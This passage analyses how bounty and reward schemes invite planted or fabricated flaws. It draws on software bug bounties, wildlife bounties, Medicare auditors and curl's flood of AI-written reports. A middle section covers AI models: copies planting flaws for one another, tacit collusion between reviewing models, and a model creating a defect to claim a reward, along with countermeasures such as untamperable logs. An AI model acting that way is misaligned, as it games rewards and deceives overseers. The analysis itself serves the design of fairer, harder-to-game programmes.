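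Mozilla also reserves seven days for its own automated tools to find the same bug. Many of these tools are fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what makes it crash. The period used to be four days from when a change entered the main copy of the code (*Bug Bounty Program Updates*). Mozilla extended it in March 2026 because duplicate reports had increased and some researchers were racing the tools, and acknowledged that the longer period might affect more reports (*Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026*, 2026).

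The reserve is meant to avoid paying for bugs that Mozilla would find anyway, but it also hurts hasty planters. If the tools catch 80% of crude memory errors within a week, four in five planted flaws of that kind earn nothing. A planter can get around this by leaving out a permission check, because the omission doesn't cause a crash. Honest finders gain nothing by holding their reports until the eighth day, provided the week still runs from the code change, because a flaw that the tools find on day five earns them nothing either way.

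Microsoft's terms, updated on 20 November 2026, have a broader exclusion. They bar employees, their parents, siblings, spouses and children, and anyone who lives with them. This covers the relatives a developer might trust most, but not friends who live elsewhere. Former employees must wait six months before submitting a report, and so must contractors who had access to the corporate network.

Microsoft's terms also require claimants to promise that the report is their own work and that they used no information owned by anyone else. An accomplice who passes on a developer's tip probably breaks that promise. Microsoft might therefore be able to refuse payment by proving that the developer tipped off the accomplice, which should be easier than proving that the developer left the flaw in on purpose.

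For Chrome, Google relies more on the age of the code. Under its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, flaws in code added within the past 48 hours earn nothing, and flaws in code up to seven days old are unlikely to earn anything. Google has also offered more for some flaws in the stable version, the one ordinary users run. A good report of memory corruption in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, could earn up to $20,000 if the flaw was in the stable version, compared with up to $10,000 under the standard rates. Paying more for older flaws makes planters wait for the higher reward, but it also gives honest hunters a reason to delay their reports. A hunter who found such a flaw in a test version could have doubled the reward by not reporting it until Google released it in the stable version.

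Those amounts are probably out of date. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that in 2026, after a surge in AI-assisted reports, Google cut the base reward for memory flaws in Chrome to $500, which it multiplies for more serious flaws.

### Finding the change that introduced a flaw

Most developers keep their code in a version control system such as Git, which stores every change with its date and author. An investigator can look up who last changed any line, but that person may only have adjusted the spacing.

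Bisection is more reliable. The investigator confirms that the attack works on the current version and fails on an old one, then tries it on the version halfway between. If it works there, the flaw arrived in the earlier half of the changes; otherwise it arrived in the later half. Each test halves the number of changes left, so 12 tests are enough to search about 4,000. Google has paid Chrome hunters a $1,000 bonus for identifying the exact change that introduced a bug, and its *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* encourages them to look for it. Google can check a hunter's answer with two tests, one on the version just before the change and one on the version just after.

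Bisection also works when the flaw is an omission. If a developer forgets to check that an invoice belongs to the customer requesting it, there is no faulty line to look up, but the attack first succeeds in the version that added the invoice page.

Bisection can point to the wrong person. Suppose one developer writes a function that fetches any invoice, which is safe because only the company's accountants can use it. Two years later, a colleague connects it to a page for customers, assuming that it checks permissions. Bisection leads to the colleague, although either developer could have prevented the flaw. Someone planting flaws deliberately could exploit this by writing the first half of a flaw and waiting for somebody else to complete it.

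The names and dates on code changes need checking too. In Git, the author's computer supplies both, so a dishonest developer can backdate a change or put another person's name on it. The company's server should keep its own record of which account sent each change and when it arrived.

A reliable code history gives investigators the author's name to compare with the finder's, but it doesn't show whether the author made the mistake deliberately or knows the finder. Investigators also have to allow for honest bug hunters who specialise in one team's code.

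### Cut-off dates

A company can avoid much of this investigation by paying only for flaws that were in the code before anyone knew about the offer. Developers can't plant flaws in response to a reward they haven't heard of. The rule also works against developers who report through accomplices, because it doesn't depend on who sends the report.

The company has to keep its plans secret until the cut-off date has passed. The chemical factories that earned carbon credits had a year or more to inflate their output because the programme became public before the records closed. A cut-off also works less well the second time, because developers can anticipate it. If the company sets a new one every January, they can plant flaws in the autumn.

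Some companies might prefer a rolling limit, which rewards reports only of flaws at least six months old, but this could do more harm than having no limit. Suppose each planted flaw has a 10% chance every month of being reported by someone else. A planter who waits six months then has a 53% chance of still being first, so the expected reward falls by about half. But planting takes so little effort that half of a large reward may still make it worthwhile.

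Meanwhile, the flaw stays in the product. Without the limit, the planter might report it the next day and the company might fix it within a week, so users would be exposed for eight days. With the limit, the average exposure is about 150 days. The limit would have to deter about 95% of planting to leave users no worse off.

A fixed cut-off doesn't have this problem, but it leaves new code without a bounty. The company could pay reviewers a flat fee to examine new code, since they would earn the same however many flaws it contained.

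### Coyotes with coordinates

Wildlife agencies have more experience checking where things came from. Utah has paid hunters $50 for each coyote since 2012 to protect young mule deer, according to KUER's *Fraud In Utah Coyote Bounty Program Prompts Regulators To Get Smart* (2018). Hunters originally handed in the scalp and lower jaw with a form stating where, when and how they had killed the animal.

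The Salt Lake Tribune's *Want to get cash for killing a coyote* (2018) describes felony fraud charges against a couple who had collected $11,850 for 237 scalps. Prosecutors alleged that other people had killed 95 of the coyotes in Nevada. For another 118, phone or work records showed that the couple were at home or at work when they claimed to be hunting. Only the remaining 24 matched the dates and places on the forms. According to KSL's *Couple accused of taking advantage of coyote bounty program faces felony charges*, the couple's high total had made officials suspicious, and investigators used warrants to get the phone records. By mid-2018 the state had found people in all five of its wildlife regions trying to claim bounties for coyotes from other states, but only one case had led to convictions.

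Some hunters lied about locations on their forms to keep their hunting spots secret rather than to commit fraud, much as some mismatched tickets in Connecticut had innocent causes. Utah responded by protecting the location data from public disclosure, which gave these hunters less reason to lie.

Since July 2019, Utah has also required hunters to photograph each coyote where it died, using an app that records the date and coordinates, instead of relying on what they wrote. The Utah Division of Wildlife Resources' *Predator control incentives*, last changed in March 2026, requires the photo to be clear enough to match the animal to the jaw the hunter later hands in. The hunter must have killed the coyote personally, in Utah, within the past 365 days. The state can keep or mark the jaw so that nobody claims for it twice, and it can refuse to register anyone convicted of a crime of dishonesty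 in the previous five years. Employees of the government's predator control services can't claim for coyotes they kill at work.

Hunters redeemed a record 11,505 scalps in the year before the 2018 reforms. They brought in 3,492 coyotes in the 2022 fiscal year and 7% more the next year, according to the Utah Division of Wildlife Resources' *Predator Program Summary 2023*. If fraud explained the whole drop, about 70% of the earlier claims would have been false, which is hard to believe. Some honest hunters probably gave up. In its *Frequently asked questions about Utah's Predator Control Program*, the division acknowledges glitches in earlier versions of the app, and the state changed several other rules during those years.

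The photo shows where the coyote died but not where it came from. A hunter could trap a coyote in Nevada, release it in Utah and shoot it there, and the photo would still be genuine and have the right coordinates. Version history has the same weakness because it records when a change arrived but not why its author made it.

The Northern Pikeminnow Sport-Reward Program protects young salmon on the Columbia and Snake rivers by paying anglers for northern pikeminnow, a fish that eats them. Its *Program Rules And Regulations* requires anglers to register each day before fishing and return to the same station before it closes. They must have caught every fish themselves that day, and the station rejects frozen ones. Someone could still bring in fresh fish from another river, but would have only a few hours to get them. The Washington Department of Fish and Wildlife's *2025 Northern Pikeminnow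 Sport-Reward Fishery begins May 1* (2025) lists much the same conditions.

The top angler in the Northern Pikeminnow Sport-Reward Program earned $159,310 in 2025, according to the programme's *Catch Cash*. The programme pays each angler $6 per fish for the first 25 in a season, $8 per fish for the next 175, and $10 per fish after that, so anglers can earn more by pooling their catches. Four friends who each bring in 200 fish earn $6,200 between them, but they would earn $7,550 if one of them claimed all 800. The rule that anglers must catch their own fish is meant to prevent this, though nobody can tell from a fresh fish who caught it.

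Photographs can be faked, too. In Florida, doctored pictures were the first clue in a case against a dive boat captain and his girlfriend, whom police accused of taking more than $10,000 from a programme to remove invasive lionfish. The Miami Herald's *Couple rips off lionfish removal program, police say* reports that prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the pair paid restitution and met other conditions. If cheats expect only to repay what they took, getting caught costs them little more than the reward, although an arrest and a newspaper story may hurt them more than the repayment.

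### Taking the money back

Under the False Claims Act, a US whistleblower law, a court can reduce an informant's share below the usual minimum if the informant planned the fraud. The court considers how much the informant helped the case when deciding on the reduction. If the informant is convicted of a crime for their part in the fraud, they get nothing.

Congress could have barred all planners from the start, but people inside a fraud often have the best evidence. Thomas Blee's confession exposed London's thief-takers. A software company could likewise reward an accomplice who reveals a developer's scheme. Developers would then have to worry that their friends could earn more by exposing them than by splitting the bounty. But this too would be a reward for finding problems, and a hunter might talk a developer into planting a flaw just to turn them in. The company would therefore have to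 refuse the reward to whoever proposed the scheme, but the hunter and the developer would probably blame each other.

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, has tried taking back fees it paid to private companies called recovery auditors. These companies earn a percentage of the improper payments they identify and recover from hospitals and doctors. Medtrade's *They're Here* puts most of these fees at 9% to 12.5% when the permanent programme began in 2009. An auditor can earn a fee by wrongly challenging a legitimate payment, which amounts to a fabricated report. But unlike a planted flaw, a wrong finding harms a hospital or doctor who can appeal it.

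In the trial programme that began in 2005, a contract from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, required an auditor to repay its fee only if the hospital won at the first level of appeal. The auditor kept the fee if the hospital won at a later level. Part B Insider's *Recovery Audit Contractors* reports that the permanent programme removed this limit, and a later CMS contract requires repayment if the auditor loses at any level.

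Suppose an auditor wrongly challenges a $10,000 payment and earns a fee of $1,250. The hospital has a 20% chance of winning its first appeal and a 50% chance of winning at some level. On average, the auditor keeps $1,000 under the trial rule and $625 under the later rule. Both amounts could easily exceed the cost of the review, so a baseless challenge can still be profitable when the only penalty for a bad finding is returning the fee.

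Under Becker and Stigler's proposal, enforcers who lose would pay the other side's legal costs. If the appeal costs the hospital $2,000, the auditor has a 50% chance of paying it and now loses $375 on average. Auditors would probably also drop some correct findings that were hard to prove.

Medicare later tried to delay the fees instead of reclaiming them. Auditors had been paid about six weeks after Medicare demanded repayment from the hospital. Under the proposed contracts, they would have waited until a disputed case passed the second of five levels of appeal, which would take 120 to 420 days, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Appeals court invalidates CMS contract with RACs*. One auditor, CGI Federal, sued. In March 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the delay broke government purchasing rules because it didn't match customary commercial practice, according to the American Hospital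 Association's *RAC contract provision would violate federal law, appeals court rules* (2015). Because the ruling applies to government purchasing, it doesn't prevent a private company from holding back bug bounties.

But holding money back can be expensive. Emily Evans, an analyst quoted by the law firm Nelson Hardiman, expected auditors to respond by asking for fees of around 20%. Interest at 15% a year over a 14-month wait would justify raising a 12% fee only to about 14%. Auditors may also have wanted compensation for risk or for being short of cash while they waited. Evans's figure was a forecast, so it doesn't show what they would have charged.

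### Rules for AI systems

A rule against paying authors for finding their own flaws is too narrow when the finder is an AI system. Another copy of the same model may have written the code, or a developer may have pasted in the model's suggestion under their own name. The company should pay only for flaws in material that neither the system nor its copies could have altered. To apply this rule, the company needs records of who had permission to make changes as well as who made them.

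| Where the flaw is | Who could have put it there | When to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Code saved before the company used the model | People or other AI systems | Whenever the flaw is real |
| Code that a copy or an earlier version could edit | The model | Never per flaw |
| A public code library | Anyone who can contribute, perhaps including the model | If that release came out before the model existed |
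| Another model's training data | Any system that wrote or selected the data | If this model and its relatives had no part in it |
| The model's own behaviour | Its training, or the model itself during the test | If copies that don't know about the offer behave the same way |

The company can publish a digital fingerprint of the saved code, a short string that would change if someone altered the code. Anyone can then check that a reported flaw was in the original.

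A strict rule may leave a model little code to search. If its copies could edit 80% of the company's code, the model can be paid only for flaws in the other 20%. The company could pay a different developer's model to search the 80%, but two models that review each other's work could each leave flaws for the other to find. They wouldn't need to communicate if each expected the other to do the same. Assigning each review at random to one of ten unrelated models would cut the chance of a planted flaw reaching the intended partner to 10%.

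AI systems also need records they can't edit. Utah's app provides better evidence than a paper form because the phone records the time and place. Similarly, separate software should log everything the AI system does as it happens, on a computer the system can't control. Each log entry can include a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the company should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider.

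Holding back rewards can serve as a bond. If the company holds each payment for a year and cancels all of a finder's unpaid rewards when it traces a planted flaw to that finder, someone with 20 unpaid rewards has far more to lose than someone with one. Human newcomers would have almost nothing at stake. For AI systems, the company could hold the rewards of all copies in one account, so that even a new copy could lose the whole amount. Punishing people for what their colleagues did would be unfair, but copies run on the same model, so dishonesty in one is evidence about the rest.

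The shared account deters a model only if the model cares about it and expects to be paid eventually. An independent trustee should hold the money and decide when rewards are forfeited, because a company that kept forfeited rewards would profit from finding the model guilty.

When the reward is a training score, there is no payment to hold back, but the grader can check where a flaw came from before giving the score, and give no points for flaws in code that the model wrote in the same session. The model in the earlier example, which reviews its own programs, would then score zero whether its work was careful or careless, so training would no longer favour carelessness. The grader wouldn't have to judge intentions. Developers would need to apply the same rule when comparing versions of the model. Otherwise they might select a version that scores well because its copies keep finding one another's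 mistakes.

### When a model reports its own defects

Mozilla's rule on authors, applied strictly, would exclude a model that reports a defect in its own behaviour, because the model isn't an outsider. Yet that model is the system best placed to notice the problem. It can also create the evidence by misbehaving during the test.

The company can instead save the model before announcing the reward, then compare copies that know about the offer with copies that don't, as with a suspicious coding session. If only the informed copies show the defect, the offer is the likely cause, but if the uninformed copies show it too, the offer didn't cause it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's claim in the $100 tournament that wanting the bounty was a form of scheming would fail this test, since a copy that hadn't heard of the bounty couldn't want it.

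Two hundred runs would usually miss a defect that appears once in 10,000 conversations. The model could help by supplying a prompt that triggers the defect, which the company would try on the uninformed copies. The prompt would have to look like something a user might write, because a message that asks a model to misbehave proves little. The test also can't rule out that a model foresaw such rewards during training and kept a defect to report later.

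### Honest finders refused

Stricter checks catch more people who plant flaws but also turn away more honest finders. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 reports describe planted flaws, and investigators flag 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. They flag 16 reports of planted flaws and 49 honest reports, so about three-quarters of the reports they flag are honest.

For this reason, refusing a payment should require less evidence than punishing someone. A company can turn down a report under a published cut-off date without accusing the finder of anything, and the finder can check the date before starting work. Before taking back earlier payments or banning a finder, the company should have evidence connecting the finder to whoever planted the flaw.

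Finders also need a way to challenge mistakes. Microsoft lets them ask for one review of a decision within 30 days, but it makes the final decision itself. By then the finder has handed over the report and has nothing left to bargain with. Someone who unfairly loses a reward may sell the next flaw to another buyer.

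## Caps, falling prices and payment for net improvement

Provenance checks are expensive and turn away some honest finders. A company can instead change its payment rules so that planted flaws earn less, whoever created them.

### A price that falls with each flaw

Suppose a company pays 1,000 for the first flaw a finder reports and 20% less for each further flaw than for the one before. The *j*th flaw earns 1,000 × 0.8^(*j* − 1). As before, finding a real flaw costs 400 and planting one costs 50. If we ignore the risk of getting caught, a finder stops when the next reward no longer covers the cost. The fifth flaw earns 410 and the sixth 328, so an honest finder stops after five. A planter stops after 14, because the fourteenth earns 55 and the fifteenth 44.

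The falling price does limit the company's losses, since it never pays one finder more than 5,000. But it drives out honest search first, because honest search costs more. The table compares it with a flat reward and with a cap of five paid reports a year, for finders who have time to find or plant 20 flaws:

| Payment rule | Real flaws reported | Honest finder's profit | Flaws planted | Planter's profit |
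|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 for every flaw | 20 | 12,000 | 20 | 19,000 |
| 20% less each time | 5 | 1,362 | 14 | 4,080 |
| 1,000 each, at most five | 5 | 3,000 | 5 | 4,750 |

Tracing and penalties still help. If the company traces 5% of planted flaws, a penalty of about 5,200 would also make the planter stop after five.

The company also has to decide whose reports lower the price. If every report lowers it for everyone, a planter who submits five flaws on the first morning cuts the next finder's reward to 328, and honest hunters never start looking. If the price falls separately for each finder, the planter can report under friends' names. Fourteen flaws reported under one name earn 4,780 in total, but under 14 names they earn 14,000, before the friends take their share.

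A falling price removes the reason to withhold a flaw, since the next report will earn less. But a company that keeps releasing new code will eventually have to raise the price again to attract bug hunters. Anyone who expects the increase has a reason to wait for it, just as they would if the bounty rose until someone reported a flaw.

### Limits on what one person can earn

In the table, the cap yields the same five real flaws as the falling price but stops the planter much sooner. One weakness is that it turns away finders who could have profitably reported a sixth real flaw, and these are likely to be the best finders. When Google raised its bounties in 2024, Wang and colleagues found that much of the increase in reports came from a small group of very productive newcomers. A cap would have affected these newcomers most.

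Finders can also get around a cap by reporting through friends, and planters can afford to pay those friends more than honest finders can. If a friend keeps 60% of each 1,000 reward, an honest finder who spent 400 to find a flaw receives 400 and gains nothing, while a planter who spent 50 still makes 350.

South Korea has used caps of this kind when paying citizens for evidence of offences, which have ranged from littering to illegal tutoring. Some people have made a living from these rewards. Local fire authorities, for example, have paid about 50,000 won for a report of a blocked emergency exit while limiting what one person can collect in a month or a year. Someone could create this problem by pushing a box in front of a fire door, then photograph it for the reward. With a limit of 300,000 won a month, that person would earn nothing more after six reports, but neither would an honest informant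 who found a seventh exit that was just as dangerous.

Caps should work better for citizens than for bug hunters, because a government can check who it is paying, while a hunter may be able to open a second account. But a family of four could still collect four times the individual limit. A cap can also become a target, as it did for the factories that produced waste gas up to their credit limits.

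A programme can instead limit how much unfinished work one person has open. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, now allow each contributor only two proposed code changes at a time. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, explained that a growing number of AI-assisted proposals had led to the limit. Contributors can propose more changes once the maintainers have dealt with their earlier ones, so the rule protects reviewers' time without restricting anyone's yearly total. For the same reason, it would do little to stop someone who plants problems and is willing to wait.

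### Sharing a fixed prize

Some programmes set the total payment in advance and divide it among the finders. Code4rena runs contests in which hunters examine a client's code and share a prize pool. Under Code4rena's *Awarding* rules, if *n* people report the same serious flaw, each receives

10 × 0.85^(*n* − 1) / *n*

shares of the pool. A sole finder gets 10 shares. Two finders get 4.25 each, or 8.5 between them. The total falls as more people report a flaw, which rewards hunters for finding things that others miss. It is also meant to stop one person from reporting the same flaw under several names.

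That works for a sole finder, whose total drops from 10 shares to 8.5 if they file twice. But if one rival has also found the flaw, filing twice raises the number of reports from two to three, each worth 2.41 shares. The cheat's total rises from 4.25 to 4.82, while the rival's falls from 4.25 to 2.41.

AgentArena's *Reward Distribution* sets out a similar rule for contests between AI systems that check code, with the money going to the people who build them. A serious flaw starts with a weight of 16 and loses one point for each duplicate, down to a minimum of 4. The finders split what remains equally. Here is what a finder gets under each rule:

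| Rivals who report the same flaw | Code4rena, filing once | Code4rena, filing twice | AgentArena, filing once | AgentArena, filing twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 8.50 | 16.00 | 15.00 |
| 1 | 4.25 | 4.82 | 7.50 | 9.33 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.07 | 4.67 | 6.50 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 2.40 | 3.67 |

A cheat who files the same flaw twice has to guess whether anyone else has found it. If there is at most one rival, filing twice pays at Code4rena only when the chance of a rival is above 73%, and under AgentArena's formula when that chance is above 35%. AI systems built on the same underlying model may often find the same flaws, so a builder could easily be that confident that a rival has found the flaw too. AgentArena would then have to rely on preventing builders from entering the same system twice.

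Code4rena has made this kind of cheating less attractive over time. *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math* (Drastic Watermelon, 2025) analysed an earlier formula that used 0.9 instead of 0.85. With 0.9, filing twice would pay once the chance of a rival passed 53%, compared with 73% under the current formula. Code4rena also adds 30% to the share of whichever report it chooses to publish. A sole finder who files once always gets that bonus on the full 10 shares. If each report of a flaw is equally likely to be chosen, the bonus raises the current threshold to 89%.

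Drastic Watermelon also pointed out that some contests tell hunters about duplicates before the contest ends. A hunter can then file once, learn that a rival has found the same flaw, and file again. Keeping duplicates secret until the deadline would prevent this, but honest hunters would wait longer for feedback.

A steeper reduction could remove the incentive altogether. If each duplicate multiplies the total by *ρ*, and *m* rivals have reported the flaw, filing twice pays when

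*ρ* > (*m* + 2) / (2*m* + 2).

To deter this, *ρ* has to be 0.75 or lower with one rival and about 0.5 with many. But if each duplicate halved the total, five people who found the same serious flaw would each get only an eighth of a share, compared with slightly more than one share under the current rule.

Companies that run ordinary bug bounties face the same choice when hunters ask to be paid for duplicates. Most pay only the first finder, which is simple but hard on someone who spends a week on a flaw and comes second. Suppose a company sets aside an extra 1,000 to be split equally among everyone who reports the same flaw. A latecomer who sends the report under nine names takes 900 of it, leaving the original finder with 100. Halving every reporter's payment each time another report arrives would stop this, but by the fifth report each payment would have fallen from 1,000 to about 62,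 barely enough to justify the paperwork.

Paying skilled hunters a grant before they start avoids the problem, because the grant doesn't depend on what they find or who finds it first. Wang and colleagues report that Google has given grants to some of its best hunters. A grant also gives nobody a reason to plant flaws, unless hunters expect the next grant to depend on how many they reported. However, some people may take the money and do little work.

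### Planted flaws in a prize contest

A fixed pool protects the client's budget but can make a planted flaw very valuable when the code has few real ones. Suppose a contest splits $50,000 equally among the serious flaws hunters find, however many there are, and a different person finds each one. If there are ten real flaws, an accomplice who reports one planted by a developer gets $4,545. If there are two, the accomplice gets $16,667. If there are none, the accomplice gets all $50,000.

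The temptation to plant a flaw is therefore greatest when the developers have done their job well. The client pays the same amount in each case, so it has less reason to investigate, while the honest hunters lose money to a fraud they can't see. Capping the payment per flaw and returning the unspent money to the client would reduce the temptation. With a $5,000 cap, the planted flaw would never earn more than it does in a contest with nine other flaws.

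Code4rena pays for minor flaws from a separate, limited pool. Each hunter puts all the minor flaws they find into one report, and the three best reports share the money, so sending in 50 trivial findings doesn't earn 50 rewards. This should discourage people from exaggerating harmless bugs as well as from planting small ones.

### Google's increase in 2024

In July 2024, Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. Wang and colleagues studied 957 flaws reported in the 18 months before the change and the six months after. The number reported rose from about 37 a month to about 50.

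The estimated elasticity was 0.206, so a 100% increase in payment goes with about 20% more flaws. Reports in the top tier responded much more strongly, with an elasticity of 7.24. But that estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 32.4) because it rests on about six flaws in the first 18 months and 20 in the next six months.

Google also launched a separate bounty for its Cloud products in October 2024, which may have attracted hunters by itself. When Wang and colleagues removed Cloud flaws from the data, the overall increase disappeared, though there was still an increase in top-tier flaws. They measured payment by the average amount Google paid, which depends on what people report as well as on the posted rates. In two comparison programmes, this average rose by 76% even though Google had not substantially changed the posted rates.

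Wang and colleagues can't rule out planting because they had no data on how many flaws existed. More searching is the more likely explanation, since outside hunters generally can't edit Google's code. Experienced hunters found more top-tier flaws after the increase, which suggests they had moved their effort to those flaws.

If finders respond to price cuts in the same way, halving the reward for ordinary flaws would reduce reports by only about a tenth. Cutting the reward for the most serious flaws could lose far more. A company that wants to make planting less profitable should therefore cut the reward for minor flaws first. This wouldn't deter someone who can plant a serious flaw, but it would reduce the reward for planting the flaws that take the least skill.

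### What happened after curl stopped paying

The curl project ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up" problems. The complaint was about fabricated reports, not planted flaws. Curl's current disclosure policy still says that the project never offers rewards.

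Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, explained in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the project first moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March without bringing back the rewards. By April, he reported, invented flaws were no longer a problem. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), the share of reports that described a confirmed vulnerability had returned to 15–16%, roughly the level before AI-written reports became common, but the number of reports had about doubled since 2025.

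The reports kept coming, and in *The pressure* (2026) Stenberg put the May rate at more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. About ten new reports arrived each day in one week of October. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg said that all of the hundreds of reports received in recent months had involved AI to some extent.

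Many hunters will evidently report flaws without being paid. They may want public credit or experience, or be testing a product they hope to sell. Some of what they find is serious. According to *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* (2026), the project brought forward its October release after somebody reported a flaw that it rated "high", a rating it had used only twice since 2021. The same release fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

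The end of payments probably explains some of the drop in fabricated reports, but AI tools were also improving quickly. When someone asked online why quality had changed in March, Stenberg, writing as bagder, replied that curl had changed nothing and "the tooling changed". In an informal poll, maintainers of more than 20 other projects told him they were seeing the same trend. One was Firefox, and Mozilla still pays for flaws in it. That points to better tools, though the poll collected maintainers' impressions, not counts of false reports.

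The rise in real reports doesn't show that ending payments made people search harder. Better tools could have increased the number even more if curl had kept paying. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone planted a flaw in curl, before or after the change.

Even an accurate report can exaggerate. In November, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that checks open-source code with AI, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the maintainers' verdicts:

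| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report described correct behaviour as a flaw and recommended a change. If the maintainers had made that change, they would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about, without anybody intending to. The 36 ordinary bugs were real mistakes that had been overstated as vulnerabilities, which a payment per vulnerability would have encouraged. But curl had also raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so some of them might have qualified a year earlier.

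Every real report also takes work, so a project can receive more reports than it can handle even if it pays nothing for them. Maintainers have to verify the flaw, fix it, find out when it was introduced and publish a warning. To share this work, curl began handling less serious reports in public on 26 October. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepted that this would give attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

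### Other cuts and pauses in 2026

In March, Google began requiring stronger proof for some reports to its open-source bounty because many AI-generated ones contained invented details or described flaws with little effect on security, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). Then, from 1 October, it stopped accepting reports of flaws in the software itself. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes Google as saying that automated submissions had risen sharply and "the vast majority" were not valid.

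Google was still offering money and still receiving bad reports months after curl's fabricated ones had faded. Payment may explain the difference, but Google and curl may also count bad reports differently. About 85% of curl's reports in April did not describe a confirmed vulnerability, yet Stenberg was pleased with them because many identified ordinary bugs. If Google counts such reports as invalid, its reports could be much like curl's.

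The pause did not affect the programme's largest rewards. Google had offered $500 to $7,500 for flaws in its most important open-source projects and up to $31,337 for supply-chain compromises, such as a leaked password that would let an attacker publish software in Google's name, according to its *OSS VRP* page. It still accepts supply-chain reports, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). A high reward evidently need not overwhelm reviewers if false claims are easy to recognise. Reviewers can check whether a password works in minutes, rather than the hours it can take to test a complicated attack on a program.

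The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs for widely used open-source software, also paused new reports because AI-assisted research had increased, SecurityWeek reported. *Google stopped paying for tails* (Martin, 2026) dates that pause to March and adds that GitHub began requiring working demonstrations of attacks in May, then cut its public rewards in July. GitHub now has separate public and private programmes, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). A private programme lets a company choose its finders, so it can offer them higher rewards without attracting reports from everyone.

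Martin cites HackerOne figures showing that submissions rose by about 76% in the year to March, while the backlog of confirmed but unfixed flaws grew 21-fold. These companies were responding to invalid reports and to more real flaws than they could fix, and none of them blamed planted flaws. Their decisions are weak evidence about planting, but they show that a reward can become too burdensome to administer even when nobody is creating flaws.

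### Paying for a smaller stock

All of these rules pay for finding flaws, but the company wants fewer flaws in its product, so it could try to pay for the reduction directly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to do this when training an AI system. Developers often add small rewards for progress, which can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned points for moving towards its goal but lost none for moving away, so it rode in circles.

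Their solution was to give every state *s* a potential *Φ*(*s*), a number that expresses how good the state is, and to reward each step by

*γΦ*(state after) − *Φ*(state before).

The discount factor *γ*, usually 1 or slightly less, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this reward doesn't change which behaviour is best in the original task.

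For software, each flaw could lower the potential by 1,000, so code with ten flaws has a potential of −10,000. If *γ* is 1, adding an eleventh flaw earns −1,000 and fixing it earns 1,000, so the planter loses the 50 it cost to plant. Fixing one of the original ten earns 1,000. If *γ* is below 1, creating a flaw and then fixing it still earns exactly as much as leaving the code alone for two steps. Similarly, the bicycle gains nothing from riding in circles, because every step away from the goal cancels a step towards it.

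This works only if somebody can count the flaws. If the company knows only about those that people have reported, the potential falls when a finder reveals a flaw, not when someone creates it:

| Action | Ordinary finding reward | Net payment, all flaws visible | Net payment, only reported flaws visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant a flaw, report it and fix it | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Find an existing flaw, report it and fix it | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

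In the last column, neither the planter nor the honest finder earns anything. The honest finder loses 1,000 by reporting the flaw and gets it back by fixing it, so anyone who reports a flaw but can't fix it ends up worse off than someone who says nothing. To make honest search worthwhile, the company has to pay for revealing hidden flaws, but this rewards planting again unless the company can also see when someone adds a flaw.

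The company could estimate the hidden stock by having two teams search separately. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the usual estimate is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30 flaws. This assumes that the teams search independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If only 8 appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 37.5. A difference of two matches would change the payment by 7,500, far more than most finders' work is worth. Two AI systems built on the same model would tend to find too many of the same flaws, making the code look safer than it is.

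Estimates like these may be good enough for deciding how much to spend on security over a year, but not for paying one person for one repair. A more practical version pays only for removing flaws that were in the code before the offer was made. Like any cut-off date, this takes away the reward for planting flaws, but it doesn't reward developers for keeping new code free of them.

Paying fully for net improvement would require charging people for the flaws they add, including honest mistakes. A developer who adds a useful feature containing one flaw would owe 1,000, while a colleague who wrote nothing would owe nothing. To avoid this, the potential would also need to include the feature's value. Negative scores would be easier to use when training an AI system than when paying a person, but the training would still need tests that catch most of the flaws the model adds.

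### Paying for fixes

A company can come closer to paying for improvement by rewarding repairs instead of reports. While its open-source bounty is paused, Google recommends its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to Google's open-source projects. Martin, writing for a company that sells security software, thinks rewarding repairs is the right lesson from the year's cuts, because AI has made reports easy to produce while repairs still take work.

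Paying for fixes should discourage fabricated reports, since maintainers are unlikely to accept a fix for a flaw that doesn't exist. It also reduces their workload. But it does not stop people from planting flaws, because someone who removed a line of code knows which line to put back.

Making payment depend on a repair may even make planting relatively more attractive. Suppose a repair costs an honest finder 200 but a planter only 20. Finding and repairing a real flaw then costs 600, while planting and repairing one costs 70, so a planter saves 530 instead of 350. With a reward of 1,000 and no penalty, a finder with time for only one report will plant a flaw unless the probability of being traced is above 53%, up from 35% when the company pays for reports alone.

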